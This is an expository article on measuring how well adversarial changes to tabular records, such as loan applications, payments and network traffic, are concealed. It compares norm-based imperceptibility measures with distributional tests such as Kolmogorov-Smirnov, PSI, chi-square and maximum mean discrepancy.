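# Measuring how well adversarial changes to tabular data are concealed by comparing distributions

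## Why a table cannot be checked by eye

Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet or a bank's customer database. Each row is a record, such as a loan application, and each column holds one attribute, such as the applicant's age. A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each record to a class, such as "will repay" or "will default". An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input, meant to make the model misclassify it, and a perturbed record is a row after that change.

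Research on adversarial perturbations began with images, where anyone can look at the altered picture and judge whether the change shows. A reader can't judge a row of numbers and codes this way. Concealability, which many papers call imperceptibility or stealthiness, is how hard it is for a specified observer to tell perturbed records from clean ones, meaning records nobody has tampered with. To measure it in tables, researchers use statistics to check whether the perturbed records still resemble clean data.

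One loan application will serve as an example. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TabAttackBench*, a comparison of attack algorithms on tabular data, print it from the German Credit dataset, a public set of 1,000 applications. An applicant aged 64 wants to borrow 2,384 Deutschmarks over 24 months for domestic appliances. The applicant's account is overdrawn, but the credit history is good, and the classifier predicts no default. In the perturbed record the amount is 4,606 marks, the term 31.3 months and the age 58.6. The other columns shown stay the same, and the classifier now predicts a default. (The benchmark counts any wrong answer as a success for the attack, which is why this applicant ends up worse off.)

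The amount has nearly doubled, so it is questionable to call these changes minor and realistic, as *TabAttackBench* does. The changes also introduce decimals, although the numerical columns of this dataset hold whole numbers, according to *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, a study of fraud detection from Sony (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021). A loan over 31.3 months would look odd only to someone who knew this.

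### A size limit as a stand-in for visibility

For images, the usual way to keep a perturbation hidden is to limit its size. Write $x$ for the original input, a list of $d$ numbers, and $\delta$ for the list of changes. The $\ell_p$ norm condenses those changes into one number:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d} |\delta_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The $\ell_p$ norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes when $p=1$, and the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one when $p=2$. The limit as $p$ grows without bound is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest single change. By convention, $\ell_0$ is the number of entries that changed. A size limit allows any perturbation whose norm is at most $\epsilon$. This makes some sense for pixels, because all pixel values share a scale from 0 to 255 and a shift of two or three steps means roughly the same thing wherever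 it occurs.

Pixel norms match human vision only roughly. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested the match on people in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* They showed participants photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and let them increase a perturbation until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. If some norm matched human vision, all the just-noticeable perturbations of one photograph would have the same size under that norm. For the 42 participants who passed the attention checks, the sizes differed. On the cat, two of the perturbations altered 288 colour values each, by equal steps, so at any given step the two were the same size under every $\ell_p$ norm. Participants noticed the one around the cat's eyes at a median of 37 steps, and the one scattered across the picture at a median of 62. Of the measures tested, the norm with $p=3$ came closest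 to human judgement, but it was still only an approximation. Sen and colleagues also looked at why 27 much-cited papers had used pixel norms, and found that half of them did so because other papers had.

### What goes wrong when pixels become columns

The first problem is that the measured size of a perturbation depends on the units. In the loan record, the changes are 7.3 months, 2,222 marks and 5.4 years, and their $\ell_2$ norm is about 2,222. Nearly all of it comes from the amount, so the norm would barely differ if the age had dropped by 40 years instead of five. If the amount is recorded in thousands of marks, the same perturbation has a norm of about 9.3, mostly from the months and years. For this reason, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, hold that $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ are meaningful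 only when every column is numerical and shares a common scale. Rescaling the columns removes the units, but whoever chooses the scaling also decides how many months of loan duration equal a year of age.

Dist
ance is an even less reliable guide for categories. A classifier needs numbers, so analysts commonly turn a category into a string of zeros and ones, called one-hot encoding. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a payment card, with Visa as [1, 0] and MasterCard as [0, 1]. Any switch of category changes two entries by exactly 1, which gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.41 and an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 1, so switching from Visa to MasterCard measures the same as switching from employed to unemployed. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for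 Tabular Machine Learning*, point out that losing a job is also the smallest possible change by number of altered columns, although it may well give a lender good reason to refuse the loan.

An attack whose budget is smaller than the fixed jump cannot change a category. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group behind the benchmark, reports two attacks run with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on a dataset of personal incomes. Neither attack altered race, sex or marital status in any of 6,513 records. Nothing in the design of the attacks protects those columns, but a budget of 0.3 does not allow a jump of 1.

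How noticeable a change is also depends on the column's spread. If nearly all of a bank's customers pay between 4.9 and 5.1 per cent interest, raising a rate from 5.1 to 5.6 per cent makes it stand out, while adding half a mark to a loan of 2,384 marks would go unnoticed.

Some columns are also bound to each other by a rule. In a dataset of criminal defendants, He and colleagues found a record in which DeepFool, an attack algorithm from image research, had changed an age from 80 to 18 but left the age group at "Greater than 45". That change is very large by any norm, but a change from 46 to 44 would produce the same contradiction at about a thirtieth of the distance. Itzhakev and colleagues give the example of body mass index, which is calculated from height and weight. Changing the weight alone, even slightly, makes the record inconsistent.

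### An imagined expert

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, were the first to set out the problem for tables in general. Their example is a loan applicant who alters an application so that the bank's model will approve it, while a human expert may also read the form. They argued that columns, unlike pixels, are not interchangeable, because the expert cares about some and skims the rest. Salary, for example, matters more to a lender than the number of pets. They therefore gave each column $j$ a weight $v_j$ and measured a perturbation by the norm of the weighted changes $v_j\delta_j$, so that a change to an important column counts as more visible than the same change to a trivial one.

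Ballet and colleagues based the weights on each column's Pearson correlation with the outcome rather than on expert judgment, assuming that experts look at whatever predicts the outcome. This correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and here its sign is ignored. They also left out categories without a natural order, for which such a correlation has no meaning. The assumption is a reasonable first guess, but it implies that people won't notice changes to columns that predict the outcome poorly. Changing an application to list forty pets would count as a small change by this norm, but a reader would still find it odd. The weights did not reliably protect the important columns either. When He and colleagues ran Ballet's algorithm on medical records, it changed one patient's body mass index from 29.7 to 67.1, a value they call unrealistic, even though body mass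 index was one of the two columns that mattered most to the classifier under attack.

Cartella and colleagues refined the idea for fraud detection. They assumed that investigators would mainly check 10 of the 20 columns in the German Credit data, and counted how many of those fields an attack altered. In one example, changing only the status of the applicant's account lowers the model's risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, below the cut-off of 0.192, so a rejected application is accepted. They call such examples "highly imperceptible" and think it very probable that nobody would notice them. They may be right, but no investigator looked at the examples.

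### Whether people can see the change

Published papers seem to disagree about how easily a person can spot changes to a table. He et al. say that people notice altered values in a table more readily than altered pixels. They illustrate this with a photograph of a koala, which looks the same before and after an attack, and two versions of a diabetes patient's record, which plainly differ. Itzhakev et al. say that spotting a change in tabular data takes domain expertise. They add that expert checks are subjective and do not scale, because someone has to judge every record by hand, and that checking only a few important columns can miss conflicts with the others.

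The two groups assume different observers. He and colleagues print the original record beside the perturbed one, so the reader can compare them column by column. Itzhakev and colleagues assume an observer who receives one record and must decide whether it is sound. A pair of card payments from Kireev and colleagues shows why the difference matters. The original is a payment of $267 by Visa, with an email address at epfl.ch and a billing address in Italy. In the perturbed version, the amount is the same, but the card is a MasterCard, the email address is at Gmail and the billing address is in the United Kingdom. Someone who sees both rows can easily tell that three of the four entries have changed, but the second row on its own looks like an ordinary payment by somebody in Britain.

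A fraud analyst or loan officer normally gets the second row alone. And if the original were at hand, nobody would need a sharp eye, since a program that compares the two cell by cell would find every change, however small. Concealability is therefore an interesting question only for an observer who lacks the original, and for that observer a side-by-side illustration is no evidence. (The same reservation applies to the experiment with the panda, the macaw and the cat. Sen and colleagues note that their participants had seen the unaltered photograph, which a real inspector may never do.)

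To test whether people can spot perturbed rows, researchers could mix them with clean ones, give the mixture to people who review such data for work, and count the perturbed rows they catch and the clean rows they wrongly flag. No published study appears to have done this. Itzhakev and colleagues describe some earlier work as relying on domain experts, but both Ballet's study and Cartella's include the expert only as a modelling assumption.

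The closest evidence concerns documents. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three people with experience in underwriting or loan processing and gave each a package of bank statements, pay slips and tax forms. An AI-driven editing tool had replaced the name, address and identifying numbers in every file. The reviewers did not have the originals and did not know that anyone had altered the files. Of their 132 judgements, 14 identified a real effect of the editing, and all 14 relied on mismatched identifiers, such as an account number that differed between two parts of one statement. Reviewers reported the mismatch in 9 of the 23 cases where it appeared within one file, and in 5 of the 78 where it appeared only across files. They found nothing in the 31 files without a mismatch.

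The reviewers suspected three more files because of genuine features, including a large transfer and an account with a zero balance. This suggests that experienced readers catch contradictions better than altered values, and sometimes mistake unusual but genuine details for forgery. However, the study is weak evidence for any claim about tables. It had only three reviewers, and the editing left all amounts and dates unchanged. Every file was forged, so we don't know how often the reviewers would have wrongly suspected an honest applicant. Scam.ai, the company behind the study, develops document-fraud detection.

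### Seven properties, one of them about distributions

With no human benchmark to aim at, He and colleagues broke imperceptibility down into seven properties:

- **Proximity:** the perturbed record lies close to the original, by an $\ell_p$ norm.
- **Sparsity:** few columns have changed.
- **Deviation:** the perturbed record stays in keeping with the distribution of the clean data, by the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of each column's spread and the correlations between columns.
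- **Sensitivity:** columns with a narrow spread have changed little.
- **Immutability:** columns that cannot or should not change, such as race, have stayed as they were.
- **Feasibility:** every value remains possible in practice, so that nobody is 200 years old.
- **Feature interdependency:** columns that depend on each other have changed together.

Proximity, sparsity and sensitivity compare a record with its own original, although sensitivity also uses each column's standard deviation in the clean data. Immutability, feasibility and interdependency depend on knowledge of the subject, and He and colleagues illustrate them with individual cases. They tested interdependency by checking whether a record obeyed a known rule, such as the one linking age and age group, although it could also be treated statistically. Deviation is therefore the only one of the seven properties whose purpose is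 to compare a perturbed record with a distribution. Most of the seven describe how a record was changed, which an observer cannot see without the original.

The wider literature has the same gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that introduce or apply attacks on tabular models, and checked whether each one dealt with plausibility, meaning that a perturbed record looks realistic and coherent within the expected distribution of the data, particularly to a human observer or domain expert. Eleven studies considered plausibility, five acknowledged it and 37 left it out, while all 53 reported how well the attack worked. The eleven that considered it check different things. Some round the values in whole-number columns and keep values within their normal range, one measures the distance to the nearest record in the training data, and another uses $\ell_p$ norms. Of all 53 studies, 34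 used an $\ell_p$ norm as an objective of the attack.

Some of the five papers that acknowledge plausibility dispute it. Two question whether human perception is relevant to tables. Kireev and colleagues, whom the review also counts here, think the requirement is needlessly narrow because a fraudster does not mind a visible change as long as the payment goes through. They instead limit the attacker by what each change costs. This is a fair objection to including visibility in the definition of an attack, but it does not help a bank that wants to know whether its own checks would catch one. The review's definition also combines two criteria that may conflict, fit with a distribution and an expert's judgment. A genuine applicant with an unusual life is implausible under the distribution, while an expert may accept a forgery whose values are rounded and within expected ranges.

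### Distributions and error rates

The marginal distribution of a column is how its values are spread, ignoring the other columns, while the joint distribution is how the values of all columns occur together. For example, a clean batch of 100 applications might have 50 from employed people with a salary and 50 from unemployed people without one, and a perturbed batch might have 25 for each of the four combinations of employment and salary. Half the applicants in the perturbed batch still have a job and half still draw a salary, so both marginal distributions are unchanged. The joint distribution is quite different, because 50 of the 100 records now show a combination that never occurs in the clean data.

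Statisticians use two-sample tests to decide whether two sets of records come from the same distribution. Most of these tests report a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets did come from the same distribution. Sen and colleagues compared the $\ell_1$ norms at which participants noticed two different perturbations of the panda, and got a p-value of $6.4 \times 10^{-19}$. If both perturbations became visible at the same norm, a gap this large would almost never occur by chance. A p-value is not the probability that the data are clean. A large one means only that the test found no clear difference, possibly because there were too few records to detect one.

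A detector that flags individual records is measured by its detection rate, the share of perturbed records it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean records it flags. Neither rate is enough alone, since a detector that flagged every record would have a detection rate of 100 per cent. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them perturbed, and runs a detector with a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. It flags 80 perturbed applications and 495 clean ones, so about six in seven alarms are false. A lender without the staff to investigate 575 applications may well stop using the detector.

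### Three separate questions

Much of the confusion over whether a perturbation "shows" comes from treating three questions as one. Each needs different evidence, and answering one does not answer the others.

| Question | What the observer must have | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| How far did the record move? | The original and the perturbed record | An $\ell_p$ norm |
| Does the record look unusual? | One record, and clean data to compare it with | An anomaly detector, meaning a model fitted to clean records that flags records unlike them |
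| Does the batch differ from clean data? | Many records, and clean data to compare them with | A two-sample test |

The loan application changed a lot, by 2,222 marks, but apart from the decimals it may describe a common kind of loan. The defendant's age changed only from 46 to 44, but the record is now impossible because the age group is still "Greater than 45". A batch can look suspicious even when each record in it is believable. If 500 applicants each report an income just above the level at which a lender approves loans, the incomes form a spike that clean data would not have. Conversely, a record with an 18-year-old in the over-45 group is impossible, but adding it to 10,000 sound records leaves the distribution of the batch almost unchanged.

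## Comparing one column at a time

The simplest way to compare a batch of records with clean data is one column at a time. For loan applications, this means comparing the loan amounts in the batch with those in the clean data, then the ages, then the account types. Researchers use distances, which measure how different two samples are, and two-sample tests, which check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. A distance alone doesn't show whether chance explains the difference, because even two sets of clean applications rarely match exactly.

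### Numerical columns

For a column of numbers, let $F(x)$ be the share of clean records with a value of at most $x$, and $G(x)$ the same share among the perturbed records. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_x |F(x) - G(x)|$$

If 70 per cent of clean loans are for 3,000 marks or less, but only 62 per cent of perturbed ones are, $D$ is at least 0.08. The Wasserstein-1 distance adds up the gaps along the whole column instead of taking the largest:

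$$W_1 = \int |F(x) - G(x)|\,dx$$

The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it is in the column's own units, such as marks or months.

The two measures respond to different changes. Suppose an attack raises the loan amount in 5 per cent of records. If each rise is 50 marks, $W_1$ is 2.5 marks, and if each is 50,000 marks, $W_1$ is 2,500 marks. $D$ is at most 0.05 in both cases because it cannot exceed the share of records that changed, so a few absurd values barely affect it. Shifting every value in a narrow column slightly can produce a large $D$ and a small $W_1$. At the bank where nearly everyone pays between 4.9 and 5.1 per cent interest, raising every rate by half a point gives a $D$ close to 1 and a $W_1$ of 0.5.

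Any transformation that keeps the values in order leaves the KS statistic unchanged, as *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) points out, so converting a column from marks to thousands of marks doesn't affect $D$, but it shrinks $W_1$ a thousandfold. To compare $W_1$ across columns, an analyst has to rescale them, and the choice of scale is as arbitrary as it was for the $\ell_p$ norms.

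Analysts usually turn $D$ into a test with a large-sample formula. With 1,000 rows in each sample, $D$ exceeds about 0.061 by chance one time in 20, and with 100 rows in each, about 0.19. The approximation can be poor when samples are small, according to *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026), whereas a permutation test is exact. The analyst pools the two samples, shuffles the rows, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the distance. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a distance at least as large as the observed one. The method works for $W_1$ or any other distance.

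### Categories

Many categories have no natural order. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the example of how a customer applied for credit: in a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call. The KS statistic needs an order, so it has no clear meaning here. Measures for categories instead compare $q_j$, the share of clean records in category $j$, with $p_j$, the share of perturbed records in that category.

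Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j - q_j|$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the smallest share of records that would have to switch category to make the two distributions equal. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend its complement, the overlap $\sum_j \min(p_j, q_j) = 1 - TV$, because a bank can explain it to people without statistical training.

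Two other distances come from information theory. They build on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \ln(p_j/q_j)$, which is zero when the shares agree and grows with the ratios between them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$, and the population stability index (PSI) adds the divergences in both directions:

$$JS = \tfrac{1}{2}KL(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}KL(q\,\|\,m)$$

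$$PSI = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and $JS$ cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69. $PSI$ has no upper limit. Banks use $PSI$ to check whether their current customers still resemble the customers used to build a credit model. By convention, a $PSI$ below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change.

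The chi-square test works on counts. Let $O_{ij}$ be the number of records from sample $i$ in category $j$, and $E_{ij}$ the number one would expect if both samples had the same shares:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i,j} \frac{(O_{ij} - E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}$$

The analyst compares the result with a critical value that depends on the number of categories.

Total variation gives every percentage point the same weight, while the other three measures give more weight to changes in small categories. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent adds about 35 times as much to the PSI as a rise from 50 to 51 per cent. All four apply to numerical columns once the analyst has sorted the values into bins, but none depends on how far apart the bins are. Moving a tenth of the applicants from one income band to the next gives the same total variation as moving them to the top band.

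### One change, several verdicts

Suppose a column has three categories, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the clean data and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after an attack. In effect, one record in ten has moved from the first category to the third. The total variation distance is ½(0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.10. The PSI is 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two distributions' divergences from their midpoint (0.45, 0.3 and 0.25), or about 0.008 nats.

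None of these figures depends on the number of rows, but chi-square does. With 1,000 rows in each sample, the counts are 500, 300 and 200 against 400, 300 and 300, and the expected counts are 450, 300 and 250. This gives:

$$\chi^2 = 2\times\frac{50^2}{450} + 2\times\frac{50^2}{250} \approx 31.1$$

| Measure | 100 rows in each sample | 1,000 rows in each sample | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 | none customary |
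| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.008 | 0.008 | none customary |
| PSI | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.1 |
| Chi-square | 3.1 | 31.1 | 5.99 |

With three categories, chance alone produces a chi-square statistic above the critical value of 5.99 one time in 20. The p-value is about two in ten million with 1,000 rows and 0.21 with 100 rows. The result becomes significant at the 5% level at about 193 rows in each sample. A bank that raises an alarm at a PSI of 0.1 would miss this change at any sample size, while a bank that runs a chi-square test on batches of 1,000 would almost certainly notice it. Calling the perturbation "statistically imperceptible" is therefore close to meaningless without naming the measure and the number of rows.

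The customary thresholds are also inconsistent with one another. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose another measure that, like PSI, does not account for sample size. It divides each category's change by $\sqrt{q_j(1-q_j)}$ and averages the results, weighted by the clean shares. They recommend treating values above 0.1 as practically significant. The three-category example scores 0.15, so its change is practically significant by this rule but harmless by the PSI rule.

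Large samples create the opposite problem. Multiplying every count by ten multiplies chi-square by ten, so any fixed difference in shares, however trivial, eventually exceeds the critical value, as *Critical issues with the Pearson's chi-square test* (2025) shows. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a column that is 50 per cent male in the original data and 50.5 per cent male in a new sample of 100,000 customers. A KS test gives a p-value of 0.15 per cent, although they expect most practitioners to think the change unimportant. They treat the original shares as exact. If those shares also came from a sample of 100,000, the p-value would be about 2.5 per cent, still below the usual 5 per cent threshold. The PSI of this change is 0.0001.

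PSI can mislead when samples are small. For two clean samples of $n$ and $m$ rows sorted into $k$ bins, its average value is roughly $(k-1)(1/n + 1/m)$. With ten bins and 100 rows in each sample, this is 0.18, well above the alarm level, although nothing has changed. To replace the fixed thresholds, du Pisanie and colleagues describe a simulation that draws many artificial samples of the right size from the clean shares, calculates the distance for each, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5 per cent of them exceed. By the same large-sample approximation, that threshold in the three-category example is about 0.012 with 1,000 rows in each sample and 0.12 with 100. When PSI is used as a test in this way, it agrees with the chi-square test.

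### Many columns, many chances of a false alarm

A table with 20 columns needs 20 tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the columns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in clean data is 64 per cent. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests and reports a difference only if the smallest p-value falls below this lower threshold. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes using this rule with KS tests.

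For 20 columns the threshold becomes 0.25 per cent. The correction keeps false alarms rare regardless of how the columns depend on each other, but it makes real changes harder to detect. In the three-category example, the critical value of chi-square rises from 5.99 to 11.98, so detecting the change takes about 386 rows in each sample instead of 193. A small shift in each of many columns may go undetected in all of them.

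The combination has done badly on images. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated the experiments of *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of detecting changes in datasets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, one KS test per pixel value with the Bonferroni correction detected none of the 15 adversarial shifts, using samples of 1,000. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance computed from the average similarity of whole records within and between two samples, detected about one of the 15 (7 per cent). The 2026 paper's explanation is that adversarial perturbations target the model's decision boundary and leave the distribution of each pixel almost unchanged.

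The harsh correction cannot fully explain this result, because a second version that condensed each image to 32 numbers, and so needed only 32 tests instead of 3,072, also detected nothing. But the result may not carry over to tables. An attack on a photograph can spread tiny changes over thousands of pixels, while an attack on a loan application has only 20 columns and may need to change some of them substantially.

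### Decimals, ties and rare categories

Decimals in a whole-number column, such as the loan term of 31.3 months, can account for most of the measured distance. Suppose a fifth of clean loans run for exactly 24 months, and an attack adds 0.01 months to every loan. The share of loans at or below 24 months then drops by 20 percentage points, so $D$ is at least 0.20, far above the significance threshold of 0.061 for 1,000 rows, while $W_1$ is only 0.01 months. If the analyst treats every distinct value as a category, total variation is 1, its maximum, because no perturbed value occurs in the clean data. Rounding to whole months first makes all these distances zero.

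A high score here reflects the format of the numbers more than the information they give about the loans. A rule that the column must hold whole numbers would catch every such record without any statistics, and many databases would reject the decimals anyway. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, therefore ran original and constrained versions of attacks on network-traffic records. The constrained versions round such values and leave each record with one valid category. The original version of one attack, HopSkipJump, put values of up to 247,739 into columns that should hold only 0 or 1. Comparing distributions adds information only for records that have passed basic checks like these.

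The KS test gives p-values that are too large for whole-number columns with many ties, such as ages or months, even without an attack. SciPy's *ks_2samp*, a widely used implementation, assumes that the samples are independent and come from continuous distributions, in which no two values are equal. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) explains how ties inflate the p-values for energies that a detector had sorted into bins. A perturbed column may therefore pass the test because of its ties. A permutation test avoids this bias.

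If a category occurs in only one of the two samples, the PSI is infinite. Analysts often replace the zero with a small constant, but the outcome can then depend on which constant they choose. If a category is absent from the clean data and makes up 1 per cent of the perturbed records, a constant of one in ten thousand gives a PSI of about 0.05, while one in ten billion gives about 0.18, enough to raise an alarm. Total variation is 0.01 either way, and Jensen-Shannon also stays small. Rare categories also affect the chi-square test, whose approximation becomes unreliable when expected counts fall below about five. Merging rare categories solves this, but can hide a category that an attack has introduced.

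This happened in the data of Silva and colleagues. Their clean sample of 1,000 network connections lacked at least two of the possible connection states, but every state had some records after the constrained version of HopSkipJump, so the PSI for this column would be infinite. New categories are weak evidence of tampering when the clean sample is small, however, since a state that occurs once in 1,000 connections has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from 1,000 clean rows. Comparing counts in this column can also mislead if the two samples differ in size. The number of connections in the state RST fell from 371 to 257. Silva and colleagues describe the later counts as covering only the successfully perturbed records, of which there were about 429, so the share of RST would have risen from 37 to 60 per cent. If the 257 came from all 1,000 records, the share would have fallen to 26 per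 cent.

### Measurements on perturbed tables

Few studies have published such distances for perturbed tables. Itzhakev and colleagues list the measures that five earlier papers on tabular attacks used to evaluate their results. These include success rate, number of changed columns and distance from the original record, but none compares a column's distribution before and after the attack. A later paper, Baviskar's *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), states that PSI, KS and Wasserstein distances between clean and perturbed credit data "differ non-trivially", but gives no values for them. It does report KS figures for the model's scores, 0.365 before an attack and 0.295 after it. These measure how well the scores separate borrowers who default from those who repay, so a lower figure means a worse model, not a better concealed attack.

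Acharya and Zhang (2026) use several of these measures together in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*. Their BODMAS data describes Windows programs in 2,381 columns, but they compared only one derived column, the model's malware score. For six attack variants limited to very small changes, the PSI ranged from 0.0008 to 0.067, below the alarm level of 0.1, and the KS statistic ranged from 0.012 to 0.087. A check based on MMD flagged three of the six. However, the attacks achieved very little. Between 3 and 4 per cent of the perturbed malware passed as harmless, and the model, which was just over 95 per cent accurate, might have missed much of that malware without the attacks.

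When Acharya and Zhang raised the size limit, the success rate rose from 3 to 72 per cent and the average PSI from 0.103 to 0.511. A rise in PSI is plausible, since a successful attack changes the score by definition, but 0.511 is puzzlingly low. If 72 per cent of the malware scores fall below the cut-off, where about 3 per cent did before, splitting the scores into just two bins at the cut-off gives a PSI of about 3. The average must therefore cover something other than this one set of scores. In any case, a shift in the scores does not measure how far the input columns moved.

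Figures for the input columns come from two studies by overlapping teams. Both use the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence, which is 0.088 in the three-category example. *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack designed to preserve each column's distribution. The average distance was about 0.01 on two particle-physics datasets and between 0.01 and 0.1 on Australian weather records. On hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, it was about 0.01 in the runs that fooled the model most often. LowProFool, the algorithm by Ballet and colleagues, typically produced distances two to ten times as large, so a perturbation can be small by a norm and still distort the columns. Flek and colleagues suspect that the higher weather figures come partly from columns with few distinct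 values. On the weather and hospital data, they altered only columns with many distinct values, so the results provide little evidence about categories.

Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, ran a later attack ten times on a table of simulated particle collisions with 30 numerical columns. On average, the attack changed the model's answer on 89 per cent of records. The distance, averaged over the columns, stayed below 0.02 in nine of the ten runs, less than a quarter of the distance in the three-category example. On a second dataset, with 87 columns, the attack changed 67.5 per cent of answers and the average distance was 0.045. An average can hide one badly distorted column, but even the worst column changed little in the run they plot.

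They judged the agreement by eye and noted that no threshold exists for statistical significance. Significance depends largely on the number of rows. For a column sorted into 20 bins, a distance of 0.02 between two independent samples becomes significant in a chi-square test at about 19,000 rows in each, before any correction for testing 30 columns. The samples here were not independent, because the perturbed records were altered copies of the clean ones, which removes most of the chance variation that separate batches would show. The attack was also designed to keep this distance small, so the low figures show that such a result is possible but not that it is typical of attacks. Despite the low distances, a neural network trained on clean and perturbed collisions recognised most of the perturbed ones, which suggests that the attack had changed the relationships between columns.

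## Comparing whole tables

An analyst has to compare whole records to detect a change in the relationships between columns. In the earlier example of employment and salary, the two columns always agree in the clean batch and are unrelated in the perturbed one. Half the applicants in each batch have a job and half receive a salary, so every measure that compares one column at a time is zero.

Flagging any record in which the columns disagree still separates the two batches fairly well. This rule flags half the perturbed records and no clean ones, so its accuracy on an even mix of the two is 75 per cent. No other rule can do better, because the highest possible accuracy on an even mix is $(1+TV)/2$, where $TV$ is the total variation distance between the joint distributions, here 0.5.

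With two yes/no columns, the analyst can calculate that distance by counting the four combinations. With 20 such columns, there are more than a million combinations. Most records in a batch of 1,000 could then be unique, and even two clean batches would appear to have almost nothing in common. Maximum mean discrepancy, energy distance and the classifier two-sample test avoid this problem because they don't rely on counting exact matches.

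### Maximum mean discrepancy

The calculation of MMD starts with a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that gives the similarity of two records. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls.

The analyst averages the kernel over all pairs of clean records, over all pairs of perturbed records, and over all pairs with one of each. If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages agree apart from chance. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, combine them as follows for $m$ clean records $x_i$ and $n$ perturbed records $y_j$:

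$$MMD^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j)$$

In the employment example, yes can be coded as 1 and no as 0, with a bandwidth that gives two records a similarity of 0.5 if they differ in one column. Records that differ in both columns then have a similarity of 0.25. In large batches, half of all clean pairs are identical and half differ in both columns, so their average similarity is 0.625. Among perturbed pairs, a quarter are identical, half differ in one column and a quarter differ in both, so their average similarity is 0.5625. The average between clean and perturbed records is also 0.5625. The squared MMD is therefore 0.625 + 0.5625 − 2 × 0.5625 = 0.0625.

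The MMD means little by itself because it depends on the kernel. To get a p-value, the analyst runs the same permutation test as for a single column, but shuffles whole records. The MMD is recalculated after each shuffle using the same pairwise similarities, which need calculating only once. With 1,000 records in each sample, there are about two million pairs.

Gretton and colleagues also describe a "witness function", which shows where the two samples differ. Its value for any record is proportional to the record's average similarity to the clean sample minus its average similarity to the perturbed one. This difference is +0.0625 for an employed applicant with a salary and −0.0625 for an employed applicant without one. Sorting the records by this value from highest to lowest would put the contradictory applications at the bottom.

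Whether MMD can detect such a change depends on the kernel. One plausible kernel for categorical data is the share of columns in which two records agree. With this kernel, all three averages are 0.5 and the MMD is exactly zero, because adding up separate similarities for each column does not capture how the columns combine. The Gaussian kernel avoids this by multiplying the column similarities. It is one of the kernels that Gretton and colleagues call characteristic, for which the MMD of two distributions is zero only if they are identical.

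Multiplying kernels also works for tables that mix numerical and categorical columns. The analyst can give each numerical column a Gaussian kernel and each categorical column a kernel that equals 1 for a match and some fixed lower value for a mismatch, then multiply the results. One-hot encoding the categories and applying a single Gaussian kernel to the whole record is equivalent, with the scaling of each column setting its weight. If the analyst rescales every numerical column to a standard deviation of 1, two random records differ in each such column by a squared distance of 2 on average, which is also what a category mismatch adds. This is a sensible starting point, but a change of job status may not deserve the same weight as a typical difference in loan size.

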